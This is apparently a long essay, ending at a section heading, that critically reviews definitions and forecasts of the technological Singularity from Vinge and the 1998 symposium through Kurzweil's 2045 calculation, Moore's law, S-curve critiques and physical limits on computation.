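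The lesson has exceptions. The infinity at Schwarzschild's horizon came only from his awkward coordinates. In Einstein's formula, energy goes to infinity as v approaches c. Physicists take this to mean that no object with mass can reach the speed of light, and the theory remains correct at every speed below that. An infinity is therefore a reason to look for a breakdown in the theory, but showing that there is one takes further argument.

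The argument for Vinge's Singularity is that economists, historians and novelists have tested our models of society only on a world in which people do the inventing, managing and fighting. Once much more intelligent beings do these things, the models no longer apply to a world like the one they were tested on, and there is no reason to trust them. In his 1998 replies to critics, Vinge explained the name in much the same way, as a place where a smooth, simple model fails and people need a more complicated description, which can happen without anything becoming infinite.

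This is a reasonable argument for caution, but it doesn't show that the future is "completely unknowable". A model may still be right in a range where nobody has tested it. When physicists gave up Newton's formulas for fast particles, they kept the conservation of energy and momentum and could still make predictions, because they had fast particles to experiment on and found better formulas. Nobody can run a trial society of superhuman minds, so the sensible version of Vinge's claim is that nobody can test a replacement model in advance.

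Ord argues that a hyperbola can be a good model of AI progress even though it must fail before it reaches infinity. His argument also depends on the range over which a model is valid. He would count the hyperbola a success if it predicted progress up to the point where it fails better than equally simple models, such as the exponential, and explained why growth was so fast.

This defence is sound, but it does not help Vinge. Ord's hyperbola stops applying when the explosive growth it describes has to give way to something that stays finite, whereas Vinge's models of society fail at the start of the strange period. These two breakdowns could be decades apart, so a date for the end of hyperbolic growth does not tell us when Vinge's models will fail.

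### The missing law of history

Physicists can use general relativity to calculate the curvature at every distance from the centre of a black hole, so they know roughly where they expect to need a new theory. To locate the Singularity in the same way, we would need a law of history that stays accurate until then, and we have no good candidate. The 1960 population equation came closer than most, but it failed decades before its date, for reasons unrelated to superhuman minds. Forecasts of wars, elections and oil prices already fail so often that one more failure can't mark the Singularity.

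Vinge offered the experience of science-fiction writers as evidence. Those who tried to extrapolate technology carefully felt "an opaque wall across the future", which had once seemed millions of years away and now seemed close. Their experience is some evidence of where careful extrapolation leads, but writers may also run out of ideas for ordinary reasons. Vinge thought radical ideas were becoming commonplace much faster than before, and half-joked that he might just be losing his imagination with age.

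The claim could be tested with forecasts that normally succeed. Suppose a panel answers a thousand yes-or-no questions about the world five years ahead, balanced so that guessing gets half of them right, and in normal times the panel gets 70 per cent right. If superhuman machines appeared and the score fell to 50 per cent and stayed there, that would support the prediction limit. If the score stayed at 70, that would count against it. But the result would come five years late, and a world war might have the same effect. The score would also probably decline gradually, so somebody would have to choose the score at which the Singularity had happened.

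### The 1998 symposium

The economist Robin Hanson thought that conversations about the Singularity wandered too much for anyone to criticise the idea properly. He therefore invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version, as he explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, and Vinge answered them. I. J. Good was invited but did not comment. Two weeks of open debate followed in September 1998 on the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology. A chapter by Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013), *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept*, reprinted several of the comments.

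The philosopher Nick Bostrom separated three claims that people made under the name "Singularity": that progress becomes extremely fast, which he called "Verticality", that machines become superintelligent, and that the world afterwards is unpredictable. Vinge seemed to believe all three, but Bostrom could not tell which were part of the definition. If only the first two came true, it would be unclear whether there had been no Singularity or whether there had been one and Vinge was wrong about its nature. Bostrom called this question purely verbal, but it matters to anyone testing the claim of a Singularity, because the answer determines whether a successful prediction would refute that claim.

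Bostrom thought it unfortunate that some people had made unpredictability part of the definition. This is a very strong claim, since it means that we can know nothing about the later world. We would then have no reason to try to steer events towards a good outcome, because we couldn't tell which actions would help. Bostrom predicted that a superintelligence would spread into space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent agents competed, he thought ordinary economic reasoning would let us predict some of their behaviour. And since people will build the first superintelligence, he expected it to have the values its builders gave it, unless they made a serious mistake, and the world to tend towards whatever those values favour.

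That last prediction is weaker than it appears, because the exception for mistakes may be the most likely case, and Bostrom granted that even someone who knew the values might be unable to work out what world would satisfy them best. But only one of his predictions has to be well founded to refute "completely unknowable".

Vinge had compared people facing superhuman minds to goldfish facing people. Hanson answered that goldfish fail to understand us because they lack abstract thought, whereas people have it and can apply it to minds unlike their own. In the email debate, of which fifteen selected posts survive (Finney, Hanson and colleagues 1998), Hal Finney argued that even an insect successfully predicts people in the terms that matter to it. A butterfly has no idea what a human being is, but it avoids large moving animals, some of which want to catch it. People might likewise predict a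 few simple things about superhuman minds without understanding their thoughts.

Vinge conceded a good deal. He agreed that the name's greatest weakness was its suggestion of something going to infinity, which he had never meant. When the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford objected that a small resistive term can remove any singularity, much as a braking term turns an exponential into an S-curve, Vinge replied that his version involved no infinity. He also treated very rapid progress as a plausible side effect of superintelligence rather than part of the definition. He still leaned intuitively towards strong unknowability, but had come to find a more level-headed view increasingly plausible. In his message to Finney and colleagues, he still maintained that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of continued technical progress, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively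 less understandable" than those of the past.

The new wording satisfied Hanson that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable". In *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims* (Hanson, 1998), he argued that Vinge's radical claim had always been about timing. Most thoughtful people would accept that our descendants might become unimaginable in a billion years, but Vinge was suggesting this would probably happen within a few years of the first superhuman machines. Hanson wanted an argument for that speed. When Vinge replied that the form of the later world was "not at all specified", Hanson gave up. He complained that Vinge seemed to mean by "singularity" just that "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

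Hanson was right that little remained of the claim, but the weaker version no longer contradicted everything else Vinge had written. The 1993 essay contains many confident statements about the supposedly unknowable period, including that the human era will be over, that the new minds will not be our tools, and that they will merge and copy parts of themselves over very fast connections. If the period is merely harder to understand, he can defend such statements one at a time.

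Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* defends this combination with the example of a bomb whose trigger depends on radioactive decay. We can predict that the explosion will be terrible without being able to predict when it will happen. The example does show that we can be uncertain about one thing and confident about another. But we are confident about the explosion because we understand bombs, and that understanding still applies after the trigger fires. A confident claim about the world after the Singularity likewise needs a model that still applies then, so defenders of the Singularity can't make such claims while telling critics that all models fail after it.

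### A limit for whom?

A year before the symposium, Bostrom (1997) raised another problem in *Re: Black Goo*, a reply to someone on a mailing list who had defined the Singularity as the point past which prediction becomes meaningless. Bostrom objected that this definition makes the Singularity depend on who is predicting and when. If he found a way to make one meaningful prediction about the future of intelligence, the Singularity would not occur for him, even if computing power exploded as everyone else expected. He proposed calling this limit on prediction "the horizon" and keeping "singularity" for the explosion itself.

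Michael Lorrey went further in the 1998 debate between Finney and colleagues. He argued that better technology increases people's own intelligence as they approach the supposed point, so they see farther ahead, the limit moves with them, and they never reach it. Physics has similar horizons. *Necessitating Spacetime* quotes Eddington, who thought a certain cosmological horizon was an illusion of the observer that "continually recedes as we move towards it". A traveller falling towards a black hole, by contrast, crosses its horizon within a finite time by their own watch.

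If Lorrey is right, nobody could truthfully say that the Singularity had begun for them, and no observation could confirm that it had. Vinge accepted that people who became more than human would see a horizon. But he kept the word "singularity" because he expected a change as great as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human, and because it was unclear that those who went through it would still be the same people. He pointed out that a child grows from a four-cell embryo, but it would be strange to describe that as the embryo travelling towards its horizon.

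A simpler way to stop the limit from moving is to specify whose predictions count. Speed is also relative to an observer, and it is well defined once we name the observer. We could ask whether the unaided people of 1993 could have foreseen a given year. But singularities would then be common, as they were under the weak reading of Ulam's sentence. The SF Encyclopedia records the objection that earlier versions of our culture could not have predicted our own world of phones and constant connection. To exclude those cases, Vinge has to rely on superhuman intelligence, and the failure of prediction then no longer helps identify the event.

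## 1985 to 2011: extrapolating Moore's law

Vinge offered no measurable quantity. Other writers started with one that engineers had tracked for decades, the amount of computing a dollar buys, and asked what would happen if computers did the research that increases it. If computers take two years to double their own speed, they will then work twice as fast and finish the second doubling in one year, the third in six months and the fourth in three. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, so their speed would pass every finite level within four years.

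### Computers that improve computers

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, added a budget to this loop. Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of machine learning, let c stand for the size of the computer-science community, counting both people and machines able to do their work, with c = 1 at the start. He let x stand for the computing power that a dollar buys and R for the yearly spending on such machines. He then assumed that

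c′ = Rx and (ln x)′ = kc.

In words, the community grows by as much computing as the year's money buys, and a larger community makes computing cheaper at a proportionally higher percentage rate. Solomonoff chose the constant k so that a community of size 1 would halve the price every four years, roughly the rate in 1985. Together the equations give

c′ = k(c² − 1)/2 + R,

and the c² makes the community blow up for any positive budget, however small. If the yearly budget would buy the equal of the whole human community at starting prices, the infinity comes after about four and a half years. With a tenth of that budget it takes 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21.

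Solomonoff guessed that in 1985 a computer as powerful as a human brain would cost ten million dollars, and that ten thousand of them would match the world's computer scientists. If the price halved every four years, the cost of all ten thousand would fall from 100 billion dollars to 100 million by 2025. Spending ten million dollars a year from then on would lead to the infinity in 2036.

Solomonoff wrote that infinities of this kind usually mean the equations are ceasing to be valid, and he predicted only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. But the model doesn't reach a hundredfold until six weeks before its infinity, and by then the price of computing has to halve every two weeks. No chip factory could keep up with that, so even the hundredfold prediction depends on the equations holding for longer than seems believable. It also depends on somebody having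 built a machine that can do a computer scientist's work. Solomonoff thought this would require a general theory of problem solving, and he expected the theory to take anywhere from one year to fifty.

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) left money out of his model in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*. He assumed that V = eᵂ, where W is the world's knowledge and V is the speed of computers, so each fixed addition to knowledge multiplies the speed by the same factor. How the speed changes over time then depends on who does the research.

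| Who adds to knowledge | Rate at which W grows | Speed of computers |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 1 | eᵗ, an ordinary Moore's law |
| Computers only | V | −1/t, infinite at t = 0 |
| Both | 1 + V | 1/(e⁻ᵗ − 1), infinite at t = 0 |

Moravec considered the last row the most realistic. It is almost identical to the first row long before t = 0, because people are still doing nearly all the work then.

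These equations represent human labour as the constant 1, a fixed number of people working at a steady pace. They leave out capital and factories, so every discovery immediately produces faster computers at no cost. The infinity depends on this omission. If each new generation of chips takes at least three months to manufacture, however quickly computers design it, the doublings in the opening example take 2, 1, ½, ¼, ¼, ¼ years and so on, and the total time grows without limit. Speed would still rise sixteenfold every year once each doubling took three months, but that growth is exponential, so speed would never become infinite at any date.

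Moravec did question his other assumption, V = eᵂ, calling it "surely too optimistic" because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete instead of multiplying its effect. When he weakened it by making speed merely proportional to knowledge, growth became exponential and the infinity disappeared. But when he also let the number of computers rise in proportion to knowledge, total computing power rose as W² and the infinity returned. This was the closest he came to including capital, though he still treated the extra computers as free.

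### The law of accelerating returns

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil did more than anyone to make the Singularity famous. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the 20th century by the number of calculations per second that a thousand dollars would buy, after inflation. On a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth forms a straight line, his points curved upwards. Computing per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the time he was writing.

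Moore's law covers only the last part of this graph. Kurzweil counted five successive technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Each followed an S-curve, and the next took over as that curve levelled off. Together, the curves form one long upward trend. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to succeed it. Randy Isaac of IBM thought that Moore's law was just a set of industry goals. Kurzweil replied that the trend went back to the machines of the 1890 US census. This seems a fair reply, since there was no computer industry then to set goals.

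Kurzweil had an explanation for the upward curve. Better computers help engineers to design the next ones, and this feedback alone gives exponential growth. As computing gets cheaper, people also spend more on it, which raises the growth rate itself. In his model, computing power per dollar is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows at a rate proportional to that power times total spending. If spending is constant, power grows exponentially. If spending grows exponentially, power grows doubly exponentially, which means that the exponent itself grows exponentially, as in e raised to the power eᵗ. (The solution printed in his essay is a slip. It simplifies to a constant raised to the power t², which is faster than any exponential but far slower than a double exponential. The formula that he fitted to the data is a true double exponential.)

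This explanation is weakest on spending. Kurzweil later assumed that the world would spend a trillion dollars a year on computing by 2030, roughly a hundredth of present world output. That share can rise at most another hundredfold. Once spending on computing grows no faster than the economy, the extra acceleration has to come from faster growth of the whole economy. If that spending stops growing, Kurzweil's equations give only exponential growth.

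He also changed the measure partway along the curve. From 2000 onwards, he assumed the simple calculations that neural networks use, which he thought were at least a hundred times cheaper than conventional ones. He estimated that the switch was equivalent to about six years of progress.

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) extended the law to the whole history of life. One graph plots how long ago each major event happened against the time until the next one, on logarithmic scales. Complex cells came two billion years after the origin of life, and the World Wide Web came 14 years after the personal computer. The points lie close to a straight line, and Kurzweil took this as evidence of exponential growth in order and complexity.

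*The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* instead describes these milestones as lying along a hyperbola, which does have a mathematical singularity. In both examples, the wait for the next event was about half of the time between the first event and Kurzweil's book. If every wait takes up half of the remaining time, infinitely many events fit in before the end, like the doublings that fit into four years. But the end on this graph is the zero of the horizontal axis, which Kurzweil had set at the present, so taken literally, the infinity was due at about the time he drew the graph. Moving the zero to 2045 would barely shift the points for anything older than the printing press, so almost all of the data don't help determine the date.

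The American historian Henry Adams made a similar extrapolation before Kurzweil. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) recounts that in 1904 Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the doubling of coal extraction. He later predicted that progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

### The calculation behind 2045

Kurzweil's book defines the Singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and affects people so deeply, that "human life will be irreversibly transformed". This describes a period rather than a moment, and it contains no number. It is vague in the same way as Clark's later definition. Farming and the steam engine would arguably satisfy it too.

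Kurzweil (2005), in *A singularity q + a*, gave two further criteria. The Singularity comes when progress is too fast for unenhanced human intelligence to follow. It also comes in 2045, when the machine intelligence created in that year will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. Only the last criterion leads to a date. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs the calculation, which goes roughly like this:

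1. A human brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁶ calculations per second, so ten billion brains do 10²⁶.
2. In the early 2030s a thousand dollars will buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second. The world will spend a billion times that sum each year, so each year's new computers will equal all human brains together.
3. By the mid-2040s a thousand dollars will buy 10²⁶. Each year's new computers will then be a billion times as powerful as all human brains.
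4. An expansion of that size is profound enough to count as the Singularity, whereas that of the early 2030s is not.

Getting from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ takes 30 doublings. Kurzweil's dates leave less than 15 years for them, so computing per dollar must double every five or six months. In 2005 he put the actual rate at about one doubling a year. At that rate, the same increase would take 30 years and the Singularity would arrive in the early 2060s. Most of the difference comes from assuming that growth keeps speeding up, which is the part of the law with the least support.

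AI Impacts found the billionfold threshold harder to explain than the arithmetic. If machines as powerful as all of humanity appear every year from the early 2030s, it isn't clear why the great disruption should wait until the mid-2040s. A billionfold might make sense as an upper limit, by which something drastic should surely have happened. The choice of threshold greatly affects the predicted date, as Kurzweil's 2001 essay shows by giving four dates from one curve.

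| What the money buys | Date |
|---|---|
| One human brain for $1,000 | 2023 |
| One human brain for one cent | 2037 |
| All human brains for $1,000 | 2049 |
| All human brains for one cent | 2059 |

The publisher's text for Kurzweil's later book also gives 2045, but as the year by which people will connect their brains to AI and become a million times more intelligent. This doesn't contradict the earlier criterion, because the million applies to enhanced people, while the earlier multiple applies to the machines produced in a year. Still, it is odd that the date stayed the same when the event it referred to changed.

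### A Singularity without an infinity

Kurzweil knew that equations like Moravec's reach infinity in a finite time. In an exchange with Vinge and Moravec in 2003, he rejected that result because a finite world cannot yield infinite knowledge. He likewise insists in the book that growth rates will stay finite, though steep enough to look vertical to people without enhanced brains. When the writer Kevin Kelly criticised him in the essay "The Singularity Is Always Near", Kurzweil (2006) explained in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* that he had meant a comparison with a black hole's event horizon, not with "a point of infinity".

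His argument about a finite world is correct, and the population equation had to fail for the same reason. But the argument rules out only the last part of a hyperbola, so it is no reason to prefer a double exponential for the years before. Kurzweil's equations differ from Moravec's only in assuming that computing power is proportional to knowledge. Kurzweil called this assumption conservative because innovations usually multiply one another's effects, as Moravec had assumed. If Kurzweil had included that multiplication in his model, it too would have reached infinity in a finite time.

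Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, showed that a small change to a growth equation can produce a singularity. The equation x′ = x(1 + ln x) gives a double exponential, which is finite at every date. If we square the bracketed term, x becomes infinite at t = 1.

Whether a curve becomes infinite is also a poor guide to how drastic a change would be. The solution to x′ = x¹·¹ that starts at 1 becomes infinite at t = 10. At t = 3 that solution has reached 35, while the double exponential, also starting at 1, is at about 190 million. At t = 9 the solution has reached ten billion, and the double exponential has more than 3,500 digits. The double exponential stays ahead until an extremely small fraction of a second before t = 10, so people living through either kind of growth would have little reason to care which one has a mathematical singularity.

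The best-known version of the Singularity therefore has no mathematical singularity in it. Kurzweil avoids the objection that nothing real is infinite, but his curve does not single out a date. A hyperbola becomes infinite at t*, whereas a double exponential passes smoothly through every level, so somebody must choose which level counts as the Singularity. Vinge seems to have recognised this. His September 2005 conference slides, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, list Kurzweil's and Moravec's books under "soft takeoff", a transition that takes years and whose exact beginning and end may be "a matter of debate".

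Historians who date industrialisation by the share of men making goods can justify their chosen threshold by pointing to what changed at around that share. To justify his, Kurzweil would need to name something that happens when computing power reaches a billion times that of the human race but doesn't happen at a million times.

### Modis and the S-curve

In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), a review of the book, the physicist Theodore Modis criticised the graphs of milestones. He reported that their data came from two of his own articles, which used 14 lists of major events. Two of the lists were not independent of the others, because Modis had supplied the dates for one and the other consisted of his own guesses. Another source was a biology professor's class assignment, which has since disappeared from the internet. Kurzweil then added the average of 13 of the lists and presented the total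 as 15 views of evolution.

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier had already suggested that Kurzweil chose points to fit his curves. In *ONE HALF AN ARGUMENT*, Kurzweil answered that the trends became clearer as he added more points, and asked whether anyone believed that some calculator from 1901 offered better value than a computer from 2001. This reply is convincing for computers, because people can measure calculations per dollar, but there is no similar measure for deciding what counts as a milestone. Modis later pointed out that the exponential pattern required more milestones in 2025 alone than in the whole 20th century. Although 2025 has passed, nobody can check this prediction without an agreed way to count milestones.

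Modis also complained of imprecise definitions. Kurzweil wrote that technology was nearing the "knee of the curve", where an exponential trend starts to become noticeable. Modis drew one exponential four times with different vertical scales, and the apparent knee moved from t = 70 to t = 7. The knee is therefore an artifact of the chosen scale. This also explains Kelly's title, because explosive growth always seems to be just ahead on an exponential curve.

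Modis's most general objection was that natural growth is logistic, so every exponential is the early part of an S-curve. Kurzweil agreed that each technology follows an S-curve, but argued that new technologies keep the overall trend going. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) replied that a series of S-curves itself follows a larger S-curve, which also levels off. Kurzweil accepted that too, but put the final limit well beyond this century, based on how much computation matter and energy can support.

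Early data can't settle that. A quantity that has been doubling regularly and now stands at about 100 might be on an exponential, on an S-curve with a ceiling of a million, or on one with a ceiling of 10,000.

| Further doublings of the exponential | Exponential | Ceiling of 1,000,000 | Ceiling of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 99.99 | 99.0 |
| 5 | 3,200 | 3,190 | 2,424 |
| 10 | 102,400 | 92,900 | 9,110 |
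| 20 | 105 million | 991,000 | 9,999 |

Today the three curves differ by at most 1 per cent, but after 20 more doublings the highest is ten thousand times the lowest. Modis calculated that an S-curve falls about 15 per cent behind its exponential once it has reached 13 per cent of its ceiling. A gap that size is hard to detect because computers on sale in the same year differ in value for money by much more than 15 per cent. If the data scatter by a factor of two, the bend stays hidden until growth is halfway to the ceiling. Engineers who predicted that transistors would stop shrinking relied on the size of atoms rather than the shape of the curve.

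Modis tried to find the ceiling anyway. He reinterpreted the knee as the moment when growth begins to have a serious effect on society, and judged that world population, American oil production and Moore's law reached it at between 3 and 28 per cent of their ceilings. He concluded that trends now at their knee could not grow another hundredfold, and used this to cap supercomputers at 10²⁵ operations per second, against Kurzweil's forecast of 10⁵⁰. This reasoning is weak because the knee is still a matter of opinion, three cases are very few, and for Moore's law he had to guess the ceiling he was trying to find.

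His 2012 chapter made the guess more definite. He expected the number of transistors on a processor to grow by a factor of less than eight and to level off by the late 2020s. The Intel processor he marked on his graph for 2012 had about three billion transistors, which implies a ceiling of some 25 billion. Nvidia's B200, an AI processor announced in 2024, has 208 billion, or 104 billion on each of its two pieces of silicon. An AI processor is a different kind of product from the ones Modis plotted, but his ceiling was clearly too low, so knowing that the growth is logistic did not help him forecast it.

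### The complexity brake

According to the summary in AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in 2011 that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that there are three ways to get it: understand the brain in scientific detail, duplicate a brain, or create something equivalent from scratch. They thought the necessary understanding of the brain was unlikely by 2045 without a massive acceleration of science, and they expected a "complexity brake" to slow progress instead. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they wrote that the brain's structure gets harder to understand as researchers learn more about it, because each closer look reveals more variation.

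Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil Responds*, complained that Allen had apparently not read the book and had cited only the 2001 essay. In the book, Kurzweil responds to this sort of doubt with the example of the human genome. In 1990, biochemists who had just spent a year reading a ten-thousandth of the genome doubted that anyone could read all of it in 15 years. Sequencing speed then grew exponentially, and the project finished on time. Kurzweil thought brain science was on a similar path, since the resolution of brain scans and the size of the databases were doubling every year.

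But sequencing a genome is one task repeated billions of times, and researchers knew in advance roughly how long the genome was. Nobody knows how much there is to understand about the brain, and doubling the size of a database doesn't necessarily double understanding. In 2005 Kurzweil expected a detailed understanding of how every region of the brain works within two decades. Neuroscientists are still a long way from that, which suggests that the brake was real.

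The brake did not stop AI. Engineers built systems that write programs and prove theorems by training large neural networks on vast amounts of text, without first working out how the brain does these things. This approach is closest to the last of Allen and Greaves's three ways. Allen and Greaves were probably right about neuroscience. Kurzweil was probably right to expect rapid progress in AI, but his reason for expecting the software to arrive on time was mistaken.

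### Moore's law in 2026

Markoff (2016) wrote in the *New York Times* that the whole idea of the Singularity rests on Moore's law, which seemed to be "on the verge of stalling". Whether it has stalled depends on which quantity we look at, because several that used to rise together no longer do.

The number of transistors in the largest processors has kept doubling about every two years. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 in 1971, and doubling every two years from there gives 218 billion for 2024, close to Nvidia's 208 billion. But Nvidia reached that number partly by joining two very large pieces of silicon. Growth in density, the number of transistors in a given area, has slowed a great deal. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC began mass production of its 2-nanometre chips in late 2025 and advertised a density about 15 per cent higher than that of the previous generation, which was about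 two years older, whereas Moore's law would have required an increase of 100 per cent.

Cost per transistor has improved even less. A Google engineer told a chip conference in 2023 that it had stopped falling about ten years earlier, because each new generation of factories costs so much more than the last. This matters for Kurzweil's argument because his curve tracks how much computing a dollar buys.

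Kurzweil replies that he predicted the end of Moore's law himself and always tracked computing per dollar. Designers have kept that measure rising by building chips that do huge numbers of simple, imprecise calculations at once, which suits neural networks. A talk transcribed in *Ray Kurzweil* puts the total gain since 1939 at 75 quadrillion-fold, or about 56 doublings. By his account of the earlier years, about 12 of them came before 1966. That leaves 44 in almost 60 years, or one every 16 months. This growth is remarkable, but it is slower than a doubling every year, and under his 2001 formula the doubling time should have fallen to 11 months by now.

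Other measures are less favourable to Kurzweil. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that AI chips give about 30 per cent more computing per dollar each year at the same precision. At that rate, computing per dollar doubles roughly every two and a half years, which is slower than the rate Kurzweil reported for the 1950s. On this measure the growth rate has fallen, so the double exponential is wrong.

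So the slowing of Moore's law does not refute Kurzweil, but slower growth in computing per dollar would refute his dates. The billionfold increase he expected between the early 2030s and 2045 would take about 40 years at one doubling every 16 months, and nearly 80 years at 30 per cent growth a year. Neither figure is much help in predicting Solomonoff's loop, in which how fast hardware improves depends on how much research the machines are doing. Steady gains in hardware could bring machines to the point where that loop starts, and better software could bring them there sooner.

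## 2000 to 2013: intelligence limited only by physics

Kurzweil's curve never becomes infinite, but it cannot keep rising forever in a finite world. Around 2000, several writers argued that machines could keep improving until they reached the limits set by the laws of physics. If we defined the Singularity as that limit, nothing would have to become infinite. We also wouldn't have to pick a level on a smooth curve, because the laws of physics would determine it.

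### Who proposed it

In the epilogue to *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil wrote that the Singularity "does not achieve infinite levels of computation, memory, or any other measurable attribute". He estimated that the universe could perform about 10⁹⁰ calculations per second, and that a one-kilogram computer that stays cold could perform 10⁴². That computer would have 10¹⁶ times the capacity he estimated for all human brains combined.

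Kurzweil allowed one exception to the physical limits on intelligence. If our descendants could create and colonise other universes, their intelligence could exceed any finite level, and he thought this was exactly what mathematicians say about singularities. It is not exactly the same, because exponential growth also exceeds any finite level without having a singularity. A singularity in growth also requires the quantity to increase without bound as it approaches a fixed date, and Kurzweil gave no date for colonising other universes.

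He defines the Singularity by a level of computation far below the physical limit. His criterion for 2045 is that all the computers built in that year together perform about 10³⁵ calculations per second, a ten-millionth of what he thought one cold kilogram of matter could do.

Bostrom came closer to defining a state by its upper limit, though he called the state "technological maturity". In "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013), he defined it as having capabilities that bring economic productivity and control over nature "close to the maximum that could feasibly be achieved". The definition covers all technology, not only intelligence, and a civilisation could take a million years to reach that state.

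The physicist Max Tegmark also appealed to physics in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*. According to Axios' *Life's third act* (2017), he argued that the laws of physics allow superintelligence and that the history of the universe suggests it will arise. In *Prometheus Wired*, Impett objected that Tegmark ignored the practical difficulties of building it. A claim about what physics allows would also be true even if nobody ever built another computer, so it cannot define an event.

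Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist at the Australian National University, comes closest to giving a definition. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), he used "singularity" to mean an infinite change in an observable quantity within a finite time, and conceded that physics would probably prevent one. He added that people could turn the planet into computronium, the best possible computer per unit of matter, and called this "a reasonable approximation to a true singularity". The physical maximum is therefore mainly a substitute for infinity, and few people have adopted it as the meaning of the word.

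### What one kilogram can compute

In the 1960s the mathematician Hans Bremermann derived a limit on computing speed from Einstein's E = mc² and Planck's constant, h, which links energy to frequency. A computer of mass m can perform at most mc²/h operations per second. OEIS, an online encyclopedia of number sequences, lists the limit for one kilogram as 1.36 × 10⁵⁰.

Critics objected that Bremermann had misread the uncertainty relation between energy and time. Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, used a sounder argument. To perform an operation, a computer has to change from one state to a distinguishable one, such as from 0 to 1. The physicists Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin had proved that a quantum system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds to do this, where ħ is h divided by 2π. A computer can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second.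 One kilogram of matter contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which gives 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, exactly four times Bremermann's figure. Dividing the work among many processors doesn't raise the total, because each has less energy and runs more slowly.

Heat imposes a different kind of limit. Rolf Landauer of IBM showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, puts this minimum at 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. If Lloyd's computer erased one bit per operation at that temperature, it would need the power output of about 4,000 Suns.

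But Landauer's limit applies only to erasing bits. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can do any calculation in steps that could also run backwards, so it never has to erase anything. Such a computer could in principle work without producing heat, but every real computer makes errors, and correcting them means erasing the incorrect bits, which produces heat.

The Bekenstein bound limits how much memory a physical system can have. A sphere of radius R that contains energy E can hold at most 2πER/(ħc ln 2) bits, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. The limit is 44 bits for a proton and about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits for a one-kilogram ball with a volume of one litre. The limit for the ball is far too high to be a realistic estimate of its memory. Lloyd estimated how many different states a kilogram's worth of radiation could take in one litre, which gave a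 capacity of about 2 × 10³¹ bits.

Lloyd called his imaginary machine the "ultimate laptop". To reach its full speed and memory, it would have to turn all its matter into energy, and its memory would look like a thermonuclear explosion at about 600 million degrees. Its error rate would have to stay below one in ten billion operations, because it would have to remove errors through its surface. Even then, it would give off 4 × 10²⁶ watts, as much as the Sun. Lloyd concluded that a real computer would have to run more slowly. He estimated that one that stayed solid and stored one bit on each atomic nucleus could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations per second.

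Physicists may still lower these figures. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that gravity reduces the laptop's limit a thousandfold for parallel calculations and a billionfold for those done one step at a time. So "the most that physics allows" depends partly on which physics we accept.

### 116 doublings

Nvidia's B200 chip performs about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on eight-bit numbers. Lloyd's limit is about 10³⁵ times higher, or 116 doublings. If each doubling takes two years, as in the usual version of Moore's law, chips would reach the limit in 2256, 232 years after the B200 was announced in 2024.

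| Limit for one kilogram | Operations per second | Doublings from the B200 | Years, at two per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matter (Lloyd) | 10⁴⁰ | 81 | 162 |
| Cold computer (Kurzweil) | 10⁴² | 87 | 174 |
| Bremermann's limit | 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ | 114 | 228 |
| Ultimate laptop (Lloyd) | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ | 116 | 232 |

In 2000 Lloyd made a similar calculation and got 250 years, though he thought it highly unlikely that Moore's law would last that long.

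The comparison is loose because multiplying two eight-bit numbers takes hundreds of elementary steps, the chip does not weigh exactly a kilogram, and people count operations differently. Lloyd put the computers of his day at 10¹⁰ operations per second, while Science News' *Going to digital extremes*, reporting his work, put the best chips at 10¹³. But a thousandfold error changes the answer by only ten doublings, or 20 years.

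The doubling time matters much more. Reaching the ceiling takes 116 years at one doubling a year and less than ten at one a month. Physics determines roughly how many doublings are possible but not how long each one takes, so the ceiling alone is not enough to predict when it would be reached.

The physical limit doesn't provide a clear threshold either, unless machines have to reach it exactly. Bostrom's definition requires only that a civilisation be "close" to the maximum. A perfect computer made of ordinary matter would run at less than a ten-billionth of the speed of the ultimate laptop. Engineers may never exceed that speed without turning their computers into fireballs, but as a ratio it is not close to the maximum.

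It is also odd to call a maximum a turning point. If Kurzweil is even roughly right about the human brain, machines would far outnumber and outpace people after the first few dozen of the 116 doublings, so the change people wanted to name would happen long before the maximum.

### Faster or more intelligent?

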